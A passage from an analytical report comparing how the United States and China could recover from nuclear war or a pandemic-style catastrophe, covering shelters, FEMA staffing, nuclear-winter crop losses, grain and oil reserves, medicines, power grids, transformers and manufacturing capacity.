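Chinese law encourages peacetime use of shelters, and many serve as parking garages, shops or storerooms. In Beijing, landlords rented shelter rooms to migrant workers until the city began to clear them out around 2011. The income helps pay for maintenance, but before a garage can be used as a shelter, someone has to clear it, seal the extra openings and get the filters running. Builders have often left part of that work until a crisis, when it could take days or weeks.

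The quality of China's shelters is the biggest unknown. China's design code has one class of shelter for nuclear and conventional attack and another for conventional attack only, so floor area is a poor guide to blast protection. Either class would stop most fallout, since both are underground and usually have a concrete building on top.

Corruption may have weakened both classes. Around 2020 and 2021, Chinese anti-corruption investigators targeted civil air defense offices in several provinces. Officials typically took bribes to reduce developers' fees or steered orders for blast doors and other equipment to favored companies. Nobody knows how many doors and filters would fail as a result, but the record of the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, is discouraging. As Kristensen and colleagues recount, American intelligence reports in 2024 described missile silos with lids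 that did not work properly because of corruption. If inspectors missed or ignored such faults at nuclear missile sites, similar ones could be common in basement shelters that nobody expects to use.

### Civil defense in the United States

The United States once had a national shelter program and let it lapse. After President Kennedy called for one in 1961, federal surveyors marked fallout shelters in existing buildings, and the government stocked many of them with food and water. It never built a large network of new shelters. In the 1970s officials began planning to evacuate cities instead, but they dropped those plans in the 1980s, and Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act in 1994. Many of the basements marked as shelters still exist, but the supplies are gone.

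The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), founded in 1979, took over civil defense and now deals mainly with storms, floods and fires. By law, it steps in when a disaster is too much for state and local governments. Even ordinary disasters can leave it short of staff. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, says that FEMA deployed a record 13,500 employees after two hurricanes hit the Southeast in the fall of 2024. That November, only 4% of its main field workforce was still available. Catastrophe B would create at least a hundred disaster areas in a day, each worse than either hurricane's.

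FEMA has since shrunk from an average of about 25,100 employees in fiscal year 2025 to about 21,000 in April 2026. It withdrew its strategic plan in 2025, and between January 2025 and July 2026 it had four acting heads and no Senate-confirmed administrator. GAO found that the agency had cut staff without checking whether it would still have enough to carry out its legal duties. The administration had planned to halve the workforce, but a federal judge ruled in September 2026 that the plan was unlawful (Williams 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*).

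In the first hours after a nuclear attack, most of this would make little difference. FEMA (2019) publicized a talk by the radiation specialist Brooke Buddemeier, who said that the most important life-saving decisions are made in the first minutes and hours, and would not come from Washington. A smaller cut may matter more. In September 2025, FEMA closed the division that taught the public how to prepare for disasters, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump's FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026). A country without public shelters depends on people knowing to go indoors and stay there.

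The lost staff would matter more in the following months, when somebody would have to move food, fuel and repair crews between regions. A review council appointed by President Trump recommended in May 2026 that state and local governments take over much of disaster response, according to NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says*. Stronger state agencies would help if Washington were destroyed. But a state that had just lost its largest city would need outside help, and a hundred-warhead attack would leave many states in that position at once.

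China probably has better protection against fallout, because it requires shelters to be built, has local offices to run them, and has millions of people living above concrete basements. How much better depends on how well the shelters are maintained, which outsiders can't inspect. Good shelters would leave a country with more engineers and farm workers, but it would have to start feeding the additional survivors within days from the same food stocks.

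## Food and medicine in the first years

How long those food stocks would have to last depends on later harvests. In Catastrophe A the weather stays normal. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could ruin several harvests in a row, though scientists disagree about how likely that is.

### How soot cuts harvests

Burning cities give off soot, black particles that absorb sunlight. Rain washes most smoke out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere above it can stay for years because there is almost no rain there. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air, and the warm air carries the soot higher. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, smoke from Australia's wildfires rose from 14 to 30 kilometers between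 January and March 2020.

The soot spreads around the world and shades the ground. The land cools, rainfall declines and the growing season shortens, so crops ripen late or die in the cold. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) summarizes the main estimate of the effect on food, which Xia, Robock and colleagues published in *Nature Food* in 2022. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, then used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight in a model of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, and the ocean conditions in a fishery model.

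The five smaller cases were wars between India and Pakistan, ranging from 100 weapons of 15 kilotons to 500 of 100 kilotons, all exploding on urban targets. In the largest case, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons struck the United States, Russia, China and four other countries. The team assumed that food trade stopped and that people ate all stored food in the first year. The table gives the change in food calories in the second year, compared with 2010.

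| Soot in the stratosphere | US, animals fed as usual | US, half of feed goes to people | China, animals fed as usual | China, half of feed goes to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | −11% | +71% | −14% | −2% |
| 16 million tonnes | −46% | −1% | −47% | −41% |
| 27 million tonnes | −62% | −33% | −64% | −60% |
| 37 million tonnes | −76% | −60% | −78% | −75% |
| 47 million tonnes | −86% | −79% | −84% | −82% |
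| 150 million tonnes | −99% | −99% | −99.5% | −99.6% |

If farmers kept feeding their animals as usual, the two countries would lose about the same share of their food. If people ate half of the feed instead, the United States would do much better, because it grows so much corn and soy for livestock, while China would gain little. In the largest case, there is almost no feed to divert, and the American advantage disappears. In most of the cases tested, giving up livestock altogether while still sending only half of the feed to people made things slightly worse, presumably because cattle and sheep turn grass into food.

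These figures leave out shortages of fuel, fertilizer and farm workers, which would make hunger worse. They also leave out changes that would help, such as switching to hardier crops, and they don't subtract the people the war kills. Other research suggests that crop losses could be smaller or larger. A Penn State team found that the largest case would cut world corn production by 80%, PreventionWeb reported, somewhat less than the roughly 90% that Xia's team found for its four crops combined. For *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew real plants in chambers that imitated a nuclear winter. Wheat stems collapsed under their own weight in temperate conditions, a kind of failure that crop models don't include. Wheat, canola and potatoes did produce usable yields in tropical conditions, which could help China slightly, since it has more farmland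 in the far south.

### How much soot would rise

Scientists mostly agree that several million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether city fires would put it there. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. Their climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies when they placed 5 million tonnes of soot about 9 to 13 kilometers up. But they found no nuclear winter when they also simulated the fires, which produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot. Nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometers, where weather soon removes it.

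*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to how each side models the source of the soot and the type of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge into one column of hot air that can carry smoke very high. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945, but the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because there was less to burn and hills shielded part of the city.

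Moisture also pushes the smoke higher, because water vapor releases heat as it condenses. In *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, Tarshish and Romps (2022) calculated that a dry plume would have to start at least 60°C warmer than the surrounding air to reach the stratosphere. The dry firestorms they simulated reached at most about half that temperature difference. The Los Alamos fire simulations left out the heat from condensation, so they probably understate how high the smoke would go. However, condensation also produces rain, which could wash soot out of the plume as it rises. The National Academies found no experimental data on how well rain removes soot from nuclear fires.

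The National Academies committee did no modeling of its own and largely avoided taking sides. It concluded that the greatest uncertainties are about the fires and how people would respond. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that weapons laboratories have an institutional interest in playing down nuclear winter. That may be true, but Robock and colleagues also have a policy aim, since they want governments to account for nuclear winter in their war plans. Neither motive is much evidence of how high smoke rises. In a newer simulation that used a different climate model, described in the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, even a small war cooled the United States by about 4°C in the first year. This supports the climate half of the argument but doesn't settle the question about fires.

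The case with 150 million tonnes of soot looks too high for Catastrophe C. It would take 4,400 warheads on urban targets, and the United States, Russia and China together have about 3,500 deployed. The National Academies' largest scenario uses 2,000. If soot rose in proportion to warheads, 2,000 would produce about 70 million tonnes, which would still be worse for both countries than the 47-million-tonne case. If the Los Alamos team is right about fires, there could be far less soot.

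Catastrophe B assumes only some cooling, which fits the first two rows of the table better than the rest. Such limited cooling is plausible if many of the warheads hit silos in deserts and on open plains, where there is little to burn. Several hundred warheads on cities could damage harvests much more than the case assumes.

### Farmland, imports and reserves

The United States has roughly five times as much cropland per person as China. It normally exports a large part of its wheat and soybeans, turns about a third of its corn into ethanol for cars, and feeds much of the rest to animals. China grows nearly all of its rice and wheat, but it imports more than 100 million tonnes of soybeans a year, over 80% of what it uses, mostly from Brazil. Chinese factories crush them into cooking oil and feed for pigs and chickens. In Catastrophe B, those shipments would stop for years, and Russia could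 replace only a small part of them. Chinese people would lose much of their meat and cooking oil but would still have rice and noodles.

China stores grain to make up for this weakness. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that China ends each season with about 400 million tonnes of corn, wheat and rice in stock, around half of the world's total. The Chinese government owns much of this grain and requires provinces that buy most of their grain from elsewhere to hold six months' supply. The United States has had no government grain reserve since it sold the last of its emergency wheat in 2008, so its stocks belong to farmers and companies.

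The American figures are reliable because the Department of Agriculture surveys farms and storage companies every quarter. The Chinese figures are much less reliable because China treats the size of its reserves as a state secret. The department has to estimate them by adding up harvests and imports and subtracting estimated use, and any error carries over into the next year. In 2018, after China revised its past harvests, the department raised its estimate of Chinese corn stocks by about 150 million tonnes in one month. Some of the Chinese grain may also be old or missing. Since 2021, Chinese anti-corruption investigators have pursued grain officials across the country, some of them for recording purchases that never took place.

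### How many months the grain would last

The number of months that stored grain could feed a population is

months = S × e × (1 − w) ÷ (30 × P × r)

where S is the stock in kilograms, e the calories per kilogram, w the share lost to milling and spoilage, P the population and r the daily ration. The calculation below assumes 3,500 calories per kilogram, losses of 15% and a ration of 2,100 calories, a common planning figure for emergency aid. Each person then needs about 0.7 kilograms of grain a day. It also assumes that nobody dies, no grain burns, people eat nothing else, and animals and ethanol plants get none of the corn.

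| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 340 million | 1.4 billion |
| Grain needed per month | 7.2 million tonnes | 30 million tonnes |
| Stock at the end of the season | 80 million tonnes | 400 million tonnes |
| How long it would last | 11 months | 13 months |
| Stock in early December | 350 million tonnes | 800 million tonnes |
| How long it would last | 49 months | 27 months |

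The end-of-season stocks are for 2025–26 and cover corn and wheat in the United States, and corn, wheat and rice in China. The American December figure is the 2024 count, which was lower than the 2025 count. The Chinese figure is a rough calculation that adds a normal harvest to the old stock and subtracts a few months of use.

The season therefore matters more than the size of China's reserve. Just before the harvest, China could feed itself slightly longer than the United States could. In late fall, when the three catastrophes begin, the United States could feed itself almost twice as long as China. But it would have to act quickly, because in a normal month Americans eat, feed to animals, turn into ethanol or export about five months' worth of these rations.

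Annual harvests show a similar difference. A normal American harvest of corn, wheat and rice is about 450 million tonnes, five times what the population would need at this ration. The Chinese harvest is about 580 million tonnes, or 1.6 times the need. So American harvests could fall by about 80% before people had to draw on stocks, compared with about 40% in China.

Stocks could still carry China through a moderate nuclear winter. With 27 million tonnes of soot, and with half of the feed going to people, China would produce about 1,200 calories per person a day. Its December stock could supply the missing 900 calories for about five years if officials rationed it from the start. With as much as 150 million tonnes of soot, even the American stock would run out before the climate recovered, unless many people had already died or engineers could make food without crops. *Society's Resilience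 to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could build that kind of food production before its supplies ran out, though it describes a total loss of agriculture as unlikely even in a nuclear winter.

The calculation overstates how easily the United States could feed itself. Most of the American grain is corn meant for animals. People can eat it, but a diet of little else causes pellagra, a vitamin deficiency that killed thousands in the American South in the early twentieth century. Treating the corn with lime prevents the disease, and soybeans would add protein. Most of the grain is also in the Midwest, far from the big coastal cities, and in December more than half of the corn is on farms. The US government would have to persuade farmers to sell it, whereas China's government could open its own warehouses. American farmers might hide their grain if officials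 tried to seize it, as Russian farmers did after 1917.

### Fertilizer, diesel and machines

Neither country could keep up its normal harvests without industry. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that bombed countries would make less fertilizer and pesticide, which would cut yields more than the cold alone would. Nitrogen is the most urgent need because crops such as corn and wheat use it up every year. The United States makes most of its nitrogen fertilizer from natural gas, with about 60% of its capacity in Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas. China, the largest producer, makes it mainly from coal at plants in many provinces, so its supply would be harder to shut down with a nuclear attack. American farmers could plant more soybeans, which get nitrogen from the air, but they would harvest less grain.

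Both countries import much of their potash, another fertilizer. In Catastrophe B, the United States could still buy it from Canada, and China could buy it from Russia. In Catastrophe C, neither could, but soils usually hold enough potassium for a few seasons of smaller harvests.

A diesel shortage would endanger farming more in the United States than in China. Little more than 1% of American workers farm, and they depend on large tractors and combines. More than a fifth of Chinese workers farm, and although machines do most of the plowing and harvesting there too, plots are smaller and many villagers could do some of the work by hand. But American farms use only about a twentieth of the country's diesel, so they could keep running through a severe shortage if the government supplied them first. Spare parts and drivers might be harder to find.

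The same difference matters in Catastrophe A. If one person in ten died, both countries would still have plenty of land and grain, but an American farm could lose its only combine operator during harvest week. Such losses would cause local shortages and higher prices, with little risk of national famine.

### Medicine

China has a clear advantage in basic medicines. Generic drugs fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, and Indian companies supply nearly half of those. Indian companies buy about 70% of their imported active ingredients, the chemicals that make a drug work, from China. The United States therefore depends on China more than its direct imports indicate, although nobody outside the industry can trace exactly how much, because companies rarely have to disclose where each ingredient came from.

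Antibiotics are the weakest point. Chinese factories make most of the world's basic penicillin ingredients. The last American plant that made them closed in 2004. A factory in Tennessee produces amoxicillin, a common penicillin, but has relied on imported ingredients. Nuclear war would greatly increase the need for antibiotics, since burns become infected and radiation weakens the immune system. Antibiotics would also matter in Catastrophe A, even if the disease were a virus, because many patients would develop bacterial pneumonia.

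American stockpiles are too narrow to fill the gap for long. The Strategic National Stockpile holds antibiotics, antidotes and some radiation drugs, mainly for attacks such as an anthrax release, and was never meant to replace the ordinary drug supply. In August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to build up a six-month reserve of ingredients for about 26 critical drugs, after an earlier reserve had been left nearly empty. Even with a full reserve, the country would need working factories to turn the ingredients into pills and injections. China also has national and local medical reserves, but it publishes too little about them for a useful comparison.

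American production of medical supplies can be so concentrated that damage to one factory disrupts hospital care. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of the country's intravenous fluids. Hospitals postponed operations, and the government allowed emergency imports, including some from China. Full production took months to return, even though the rest of the country was intact and able to help.

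In Catastrophe A, the United States would probably regain its supply of medicines within a year or two, but the countries that make them would supply their own patients first. India, for example, restricted exports of 26 ingredients and drugs in March 2020. In Catastrophe B, the United States would lose direct Chinese supplies, and Indian factories would run short of Chinese ingredients. Europe would be the best remaining source because Austria has a large penicillin plant, but Europeans would need much of its output.

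In Catastrophe C, both countries would have to make their own antibiotics. Some of China's largest antibiotic plants are inland, in places such as Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, and might survive, but they would need electricity and corn that could otherwise feed hungry people. The United States would have to build new plants. During World War II, American companies went from laboratory samples of penicillin to mass production in about three years, growing the mold on a by-product of corn processing. Their industry was undamaged, so doing the same after a nuclear war would probably take at least three years.

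## Electricity and fuel

Fertilizer works, flour mills and drug factories all need electricity, and a country rebuilding its AI would need more for data centers. China has a much larger power system than the United States, but the United States produces far more oil and gas. After a catastrophe, the size of a country's power system might matter less than how soon engineers could restart part of it and keep it fueled.

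### Two very different grids

China used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). The American total was about 4.2 trillion, also a record, according to Reuters' *US Power Use to Beat Record Highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). The American fuel shares in the table come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). China's shares for coal, gas, nuclear and hydropower are approximate, as are the data center figures, which are based on International Energy Agency estimates for 2024.

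| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in 2025 | 4.2 trillion kWh | 10.4 trillion kWh |
| Use per person | 12,300 kWh | 7,400 kWh |
| Growth in 2025 | 2.8% (generation) | 5% (use) |
| Coal | 17% | 55% |
| Gas | 40% | 3% |
| Nuclear | 18% | 5% |
| Hydropower | 6% | 13% |
| Wind and solar | 18% | 22% |
| Share used by data centers | 4% | 1% |

A country that lost nine-tenths of its electricity generation could in theory still run all its data centers, because they use a small share of the total. But hospitals, water pumps and farms would get power first, and the remaining electricity would have to reach the data centers.

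China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. It built about 370 gigawatts of wind and solar in 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Industrial Info reported that American developers planned to add 86 gigawatts of all kinds in 2026.

China also has more spare generating capacity than the United States. In May 2026 it had about 4,010 gigawatts of capacity, 62% of it non-fossil, according to gov.cn (2026). The other 38%, mostly coal, comes to about 1,500 gigawatts, roughly China's peak demand in 2025. Even with no sun or wind, hydropower and nuclear plants add a margin of about a third above that peak. A similar rough calculation for the United States gives about a fifth. But China can't always use its margin. Power stations ran short of coal in 2021, and in 2022 a drought cut Sichuan's hydropower so badly that the province closed factories.

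American power reserves are shrinking. Robb (2026), who heads the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, told Congress that 13 of the 23 areas it assesses may struggle to meet demand over the next decade. Texas has paused new data center connections while it audits proposed projects. But a catastrophe would also reduce demand. A 10% fall in American electricity use would free an average of 48 gigawatts, more than four times what all the world's AI chips drew in early 2026.

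Two state companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run most of China's network. They send power from western dams, deserts and coalfields to eastern cities over ultra-high-voltage lines. The longest runs about 3,300 kilometers from Xinjiang to Anhui and can carry 12 gigawatts. The government can order the two companies to pool crews and equipment, but an attacker could shut down such a line by destroying the converter station at either end.

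The United States has three large grids, called interconnections, which cover the East, the West and most of Texas. The links between them can carry only about 2 gigawatts. A collapse in one interconnection would be unlikely to spread to the others, and Texas could restart without waiting for the rest of the country. But roughly 3,000 utilities sell power, and many other companies own plants and lines, which would make a national recovery harder to direct.

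### Restarting after a total collapse

Most large power stations can't start on their own. A coal plant needs electricity for its fans, pumps and coal mills before it can produce any. After a total grid collapse, operators therefore need a black start, in which they start a hydroelectric dam or a specially equipped gas turbine without outside power and use its output to start a larger plant nearby. Then they connect some customers, start another plant and repeat, until they have several islands of working grid that they can join together.

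The hard part is keeping supply and demand equal. If customers on an island draw more power than its generators produce, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current changes at the rate

df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency (60 hertz in the United States and 50 in China), ΔP is the shortfall, S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply full output. Suppose an American island has 500 megawatts of generators and an H of 4 seconds. If operators connect a suburb that draws 50 megawatts more than they expected, the frequency falls by 0.75 hertz per second until the generators respond. Within about a second, automatic switches begin cutting customers off to prevent another collapse. Operators therefore have to reconnect people in small blocks, and they can easily misjudge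 demand after a long outage, when heaters and refrigerators all switch on at once.

A power grid can restart quickly if its equipment is undamaged. Operators restored almost all of Spain's supply within a day of its April 2025 blackout, with help from power lines to France and Morocco. In Catastrophe B, the United States might get similar help from Canadian dams, while China has only small links to its neighbors' grids.

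Dependence on gas would make it harder for the United States to restart its power system. Most gas plants store little fuel, and some of the equipment that supplies them runs on electricity. During a cold spell in February 2021, Texas utilities mistakenly cut power to gas facilities, which left power stations with even less fuel. Walton (2026) reported in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* that pipeline limits could contribute to shortages again this winter. Coal plants usually keep weeks of fuel on site, which would give China more time to repair its supply lines.

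A nuclear explosion high above either country could cause the collapse by producing an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and overheat transformers by driving currents through long power lines. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometers away. Experts disagree about the effect on a modern grid. A commission set up by Congress warned of blackouts lasting months or years, while the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute concluded in 2019 that one explosion could black out several states but would probably damage few large transformers. China's very long lines might pick up stronger currents.

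Cyberattacks have usually done less lasting harm. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and crews restored it within hours by operating switches by hand.

### Why transformers could hold up repairs

Large power transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again near its users. Manufacturers usually build each one to order, with copper windings around a core of special steel. The largest can weigh several hundred tonnes, and only certain rail cars and trailers can carry them.

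American buyers waited only months for a transformer in 2020 but two to four years by 2024, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a council that advises the president. In mid-2025, waits averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects power stations to the grid, according to EE Power. In May 2026, ESS News reported waits of up to four years for large units (*US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*).

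The United States imports most of its power transformers. Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?* cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that imports would provide 80% of them in 2025, along with half of the smaller transformers that serve streets and buildings. American factories made about 137 large transformers in 2019, by the Department of Energy's count, and the country imported more than 600. According to POWER, some brokers say there is no real shortage and blame the waiting lists on how utilities buy. If they are right, the United States could find more usable transformers after a catastrophe than the waiting lists suggest.

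China is much better placed to supply its own transformers. It has about 60% of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity, by common industry estimates. It imports few finished units, and its manufacturers generally deliver large ones in about a year or less. It also makes more transformer steel than any other country, while the United States has only one producer. China has bought some specialized parts from Europe, such as the switches that adjust a transformer's voltage, and a war could interrupt that supply.

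In Catastrophe B, the United States could still order transformers from Mexico, Canada and Europe but would lose South Korea, an important supplier. Kitco's *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) describes a $312 million South Korean contract to supply transformers for a single American data center. Both countries could also salvage transformers from ruined cities, which would no longer need all of their substations. Engineers could move a surviving transformer to a data center if the voltages matched and the railway was open. That might take months instead of years, but salvage couldn't rebuild a national grid.

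### Puerto Rico and southern China

In September 2017, Hurricane Maria cut power to all of Puerto Rico's roughly 1.5 million electricity customers. Most power stations survived, but the storm wrecked much of the power line network, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. The island's public utility was bankrupt and had neglected maintenance. It hired a tiny Montana company for repairs and waited more than a month before asking mainland utilities for help. Poles and cables had to come by sea.

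The ice storms that hit southern China in January 2008 brought down more than 8,000 high-voltage towers and disrupted power in 13 provinces. Much of Chenzhou, a city region of more than four million people, had no power for about two weeks. Snow also blocked coal trains, so some undamaged power stations ran short of fuel. The government sent soldiers and repair crews from other provinces. It reported that most of the affected counties had power again by the Lunar New Year in early February, and that workers had largely repaired the grid by the end of March.

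China's central direction probably helped, but so did having undamaged provinces next door. American utilities can be just as fast when neighboring states are undamaged. In the same month as Maria, Hurricane Irma cut power to more than six million customers in Florida, and tens of thousands of workers, many from other states, reconnected nearly all of them within two weeks. After a nuclear war, most regions would need their own crews for local repairs, and fallout would keep some crews indoors at first. Puerto Rico's 11 months is therefore a better guide than Florida's two weeks, and may be optimistic for areas near the explosions.

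### Oil, gas and coal

The United States produced 13.7 million barrels of crude oil a day in 2025 and exported 15 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day in liquefied form. China produces a little over 4 million barrels a day. It imported a record 11.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to Troderman (2026), in *China’s crude oil imports fell in the second quarter*. China's main domestic fuel is coal, and it mines nearly 5 billion tonnes a year, about ten times as much as the United States.

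The 2026 war with Iran tested both countries. EIA estimates that from March through June, the near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, forced Gulf producers to cut oil output by an average of 9.4 million barrels a day. By late September, flows through the strait were about a million barrels a day below their prewar level, according to International Business Times' *Hormuz Oil Flows Are Near Prewar Levels* (2026), but prices were still high.

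China cut its crude imports by 30% in the second quarter compared with a year earlier, apparently without much harm to its economy, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. More than half of the cut came from China switching from adding 1.6 million barrels a day to its stockpiles to withdrawing about 0.4 million. Refineries also processed less crude, partly because the government capped fuel prices. The government restricted fuel exports to keep supplies at home, and some drivers switched to electric cars and taxis.

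China withdrew only about 33 million barrels of oil over the quarter, out of roughly 1.2 billion in storage, according to Energy Connects' *China Taps Commercial Oil Stockpiles to Help Weather Gulf Shock*. China has published no total since 2017, so the true stock is uncertain. EIA's *China, the United States, and Japan hold most strategic oil inventories* (2026) puts China's stock at nearly 1.4 billion barrels in December 2025 and the US stock at 824 million, counting company stocks in both countries.

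The United States had plenty of crude but ran its emergency stocks down much further. Its Strategic Petroleum Reserve fell from more than 415 million barrels in March to 270 million at the end of November, the lowest since 1982 (Jeles, 2026, *US strategic petroleum reserve nears 1982 record low amid global oil-market pressures*). Some of that oil was released in coordination with allies. American companies also exported more diesel because foreign buyers paid more, which left less for trucks and tractors at home. After a catastrophe, the US government would need to restrict exports quickly, as China did in 2026.

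The crisis was only a minor problem for AI. In April, Epoch AI judged that even a long crisis probably wouldn't seriously disrupt the growth of compute, though it could slow data center construction.

Hormuz was a mild test for China, which still imported 8.1 million barrels of oil a day in the second quarter. In Catastrophe B it would lose all its oil imports by sea. Its own wells and the pipelines from Russia and Kazakhstan might supply about 5 million barrels a day, if they survived. Chinese refineries processed about 14.4 million barrels a day in the second quarter of 2025. If rationing halved that, China would need to draw about 2 million barrels a day from storage. At that rate, 1.2 billion barrels would last around 20 months. However, many of the storage tanks are near the coast and easy to find from space.

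The United States would have enough crude oil in the ground but might not be able to refine it. More than half of its refining capacity is on the Gulf Coast, near all four Strategic Petroleum Reserve storage sites, so a few warheads there could cause a severe diesel shortage.

China could also move more people and goods without oil than the United States could. It has more than 40 million plug-in vehicles, over a tenth of its fleet, and has electrified about three-quarters of its railways. Almost all American freight trains run on diesel. Electric trains stop in a blackout, though, so China would need diesel locomotives to carry coal until parts of the grid were working.

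### Power for one AI site

A site that draws 100 megawatts continuously needs roughly 20 million cubic feet of gas, 1,000 tonnes of coal, or 4,000 barrels of diesel a day. A strong new well in Louisiana's Haynesville field can produce that much gas at first. The coal would fill about 13 rail cars. The diesel would take some 20 tanker trucks every day, so a data center couldn't run on its backup generators for long, especially while farms and hospitals needed the same fuel.

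Officials would also have to give AI priority over other electricity users. Current American practice is closer to the opposite. Skinner reported in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that grid operators can seek federal authority to move data centers onto their backup generators during a shortage.

In Catastrophe A, both countries could supply hundreds of megawatts to one site almost immediately, since the plants and lines would be intact and demand would be lower. The main danger would be losing too many control-room staff and line workers in the same place. The United States would have more large sites already connected, but China could probably connect a new one sooner.

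In Catastrophe B, the United States is somewhat more likely than China to get tens of megawatts to a site within months and hundreds within about a year. Some American data centers have their own gas turbines, and a gas field, a pipeline and a few turbines can work without the national grid. China would need either a dam in the southwest or a surviving coal plant near a mine, and American warheads would probably have left its grid more damaged than the American one. If the power had to come through a rebuilt grid, China's transformer factories would matter more after the first year or two, provided enough of them survived.

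In Catastrophe C, the best sites would be far from the ruined cities. The Columbia River in Washington state has large dams with data centers nearby, and so does Guizhou province in southwestern China. Less rain would reduce the output of both, and soot would block some of the sunlight that solar panels need. Neither country is clearly more likely to supply tens of megawatts in the first two years. China has a slight advantage in supplying hundreds of megawatts for many years, because without foreign trade the United States would have to rely largely on salvaged transformers to run its grid. That advantage is uncertain, since thousands of warheads could destroy most of China's transformer factories too.

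## Manufacturing depth and inland backup industry

Once a country has some electricity and fuel again, it can start to replace what it lost. That takes steel and cement for structures, machine tools to shape parts for other machines, and chemicals, electrical equipment and electronics for almost everything else. China makes far more of most of these goods than the United States, but both countries import some that are hard to do without.

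### What each country makes

Economists usually compare manufacturing by value added, which is factories' sales minus what they pay for materials and services. *Quanto vale a indústria de manufatura global?*, a compilation by the logistics software company Cargoson, puts China's share of the world total in 2024 at 27.7% and the United States' at 17.3%. Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower* uses United Nations figures for 2023, which put China at 29%, almost 12 points ahead of the United States.

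The gap is often much wider for individual goods. The table's steel figures come from the World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), and the cement figures come from Hatfield's *Cement* (2026), a US Geological Survey data sheet. The machine tool figures come from *Marktbericht 2025* (2026), the yearly report of VDW, Germany's machine tool builders' association, and the rare earth tonnages come from the Congressional Research Service (2026). The shares for chemicals and circuit boards are rough industry estimates.

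| Output in 2025 (share of world) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 82 million tonnes (4%) | 961 million tonnes (52%) |
| Cement | 84 million tonnes (2%) | 1,700 million tonnes (45%) |
| Machine tools | €6.2 billion (8%) | €27.3 billion (36%) |
| Chemicals, by sales | a little over 10% | over 40% |
| Printed circuit boards | about 4% | over half |
| Rare earths, mined | 51,000 tonnes (13%) | 270,000 tonnes (69%) |

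The American share looks larger when measured by value partly because the United States makes many expensive goods, such as aircraft and medicines, and partly because some goods cost more there. Sheet steel, for example, costs much more in the United States and Europe than elsewhere (OECD, 2026).

China would have to lose 91% of its steelmaking before its output fell to the undamaged American level. But a shortage of steel is unlikely to delay AI in either country. A large data center might need 20,000 tonnes, which American mills normally make in about two hours. China's surplus would matter more for bridges, pipelines, railways and power lines, which would affect how quickly the rest of the economy grew once survivors had enough to live on.

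Most Chinese steel also starts with imported ore. In 2024 China imported 1,238 million tonnes of iron ore, about 82% of what it used, while the United States was a net exporter. If all those imports stopped, China could still make roughly 165 million tonnes of iron a year from its own ore. Its electric furnaces, which mainly melt scrap, made about 100 million tonnes of steel in 2025. If the mines and mills survived, the total would be more than three times American output.

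American steelmaking would be easier to restart. About 71% of it uses electric furnaces, compared with 11% in China, and ruined cities would provide plenty of scrap for them. Most Chinese steel begins in blast furnaces, which burn coke around the clock. If a blast furnace loses power suddenly, the iron can solidify inside and take weeks or months to clear. An electric furnace can stop and start within hours, but it needs roughly 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne. A mill making a million tonnes a year would therefore draw over 50 megawatts on average, and it might have to compete with a data center for that power.

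### Why range can matter more than volume

Suppose that a machine needs n kinds of part and that a country makes a fraction p of all the kinds there are. If the machine's parts were a random sample, the chance that the country could make every one of them would be

P = pⁿ

If each machine needs 100 kinds of part, a country that makes 99% of all kinds could build about 37% of its machines without imports, while a country that makes 95% could build fewer than 1%. Halving the supply of every part would only halve the number of machines. The formula exaggerates the effect of missing parts, because the parts in a machine aren't a random sample and engineers can often design around a missing one. But a small gap in the range of goods can still do more harm than a large fall in output.

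Chinese officials often say that China is the only country with factories in every category of the United Nations' industrial classification. China does make a wider range of goods than the United States, but the categories are broad. A country that makes only simple lathes counts the same as one that makes the machines used to build jet engines.

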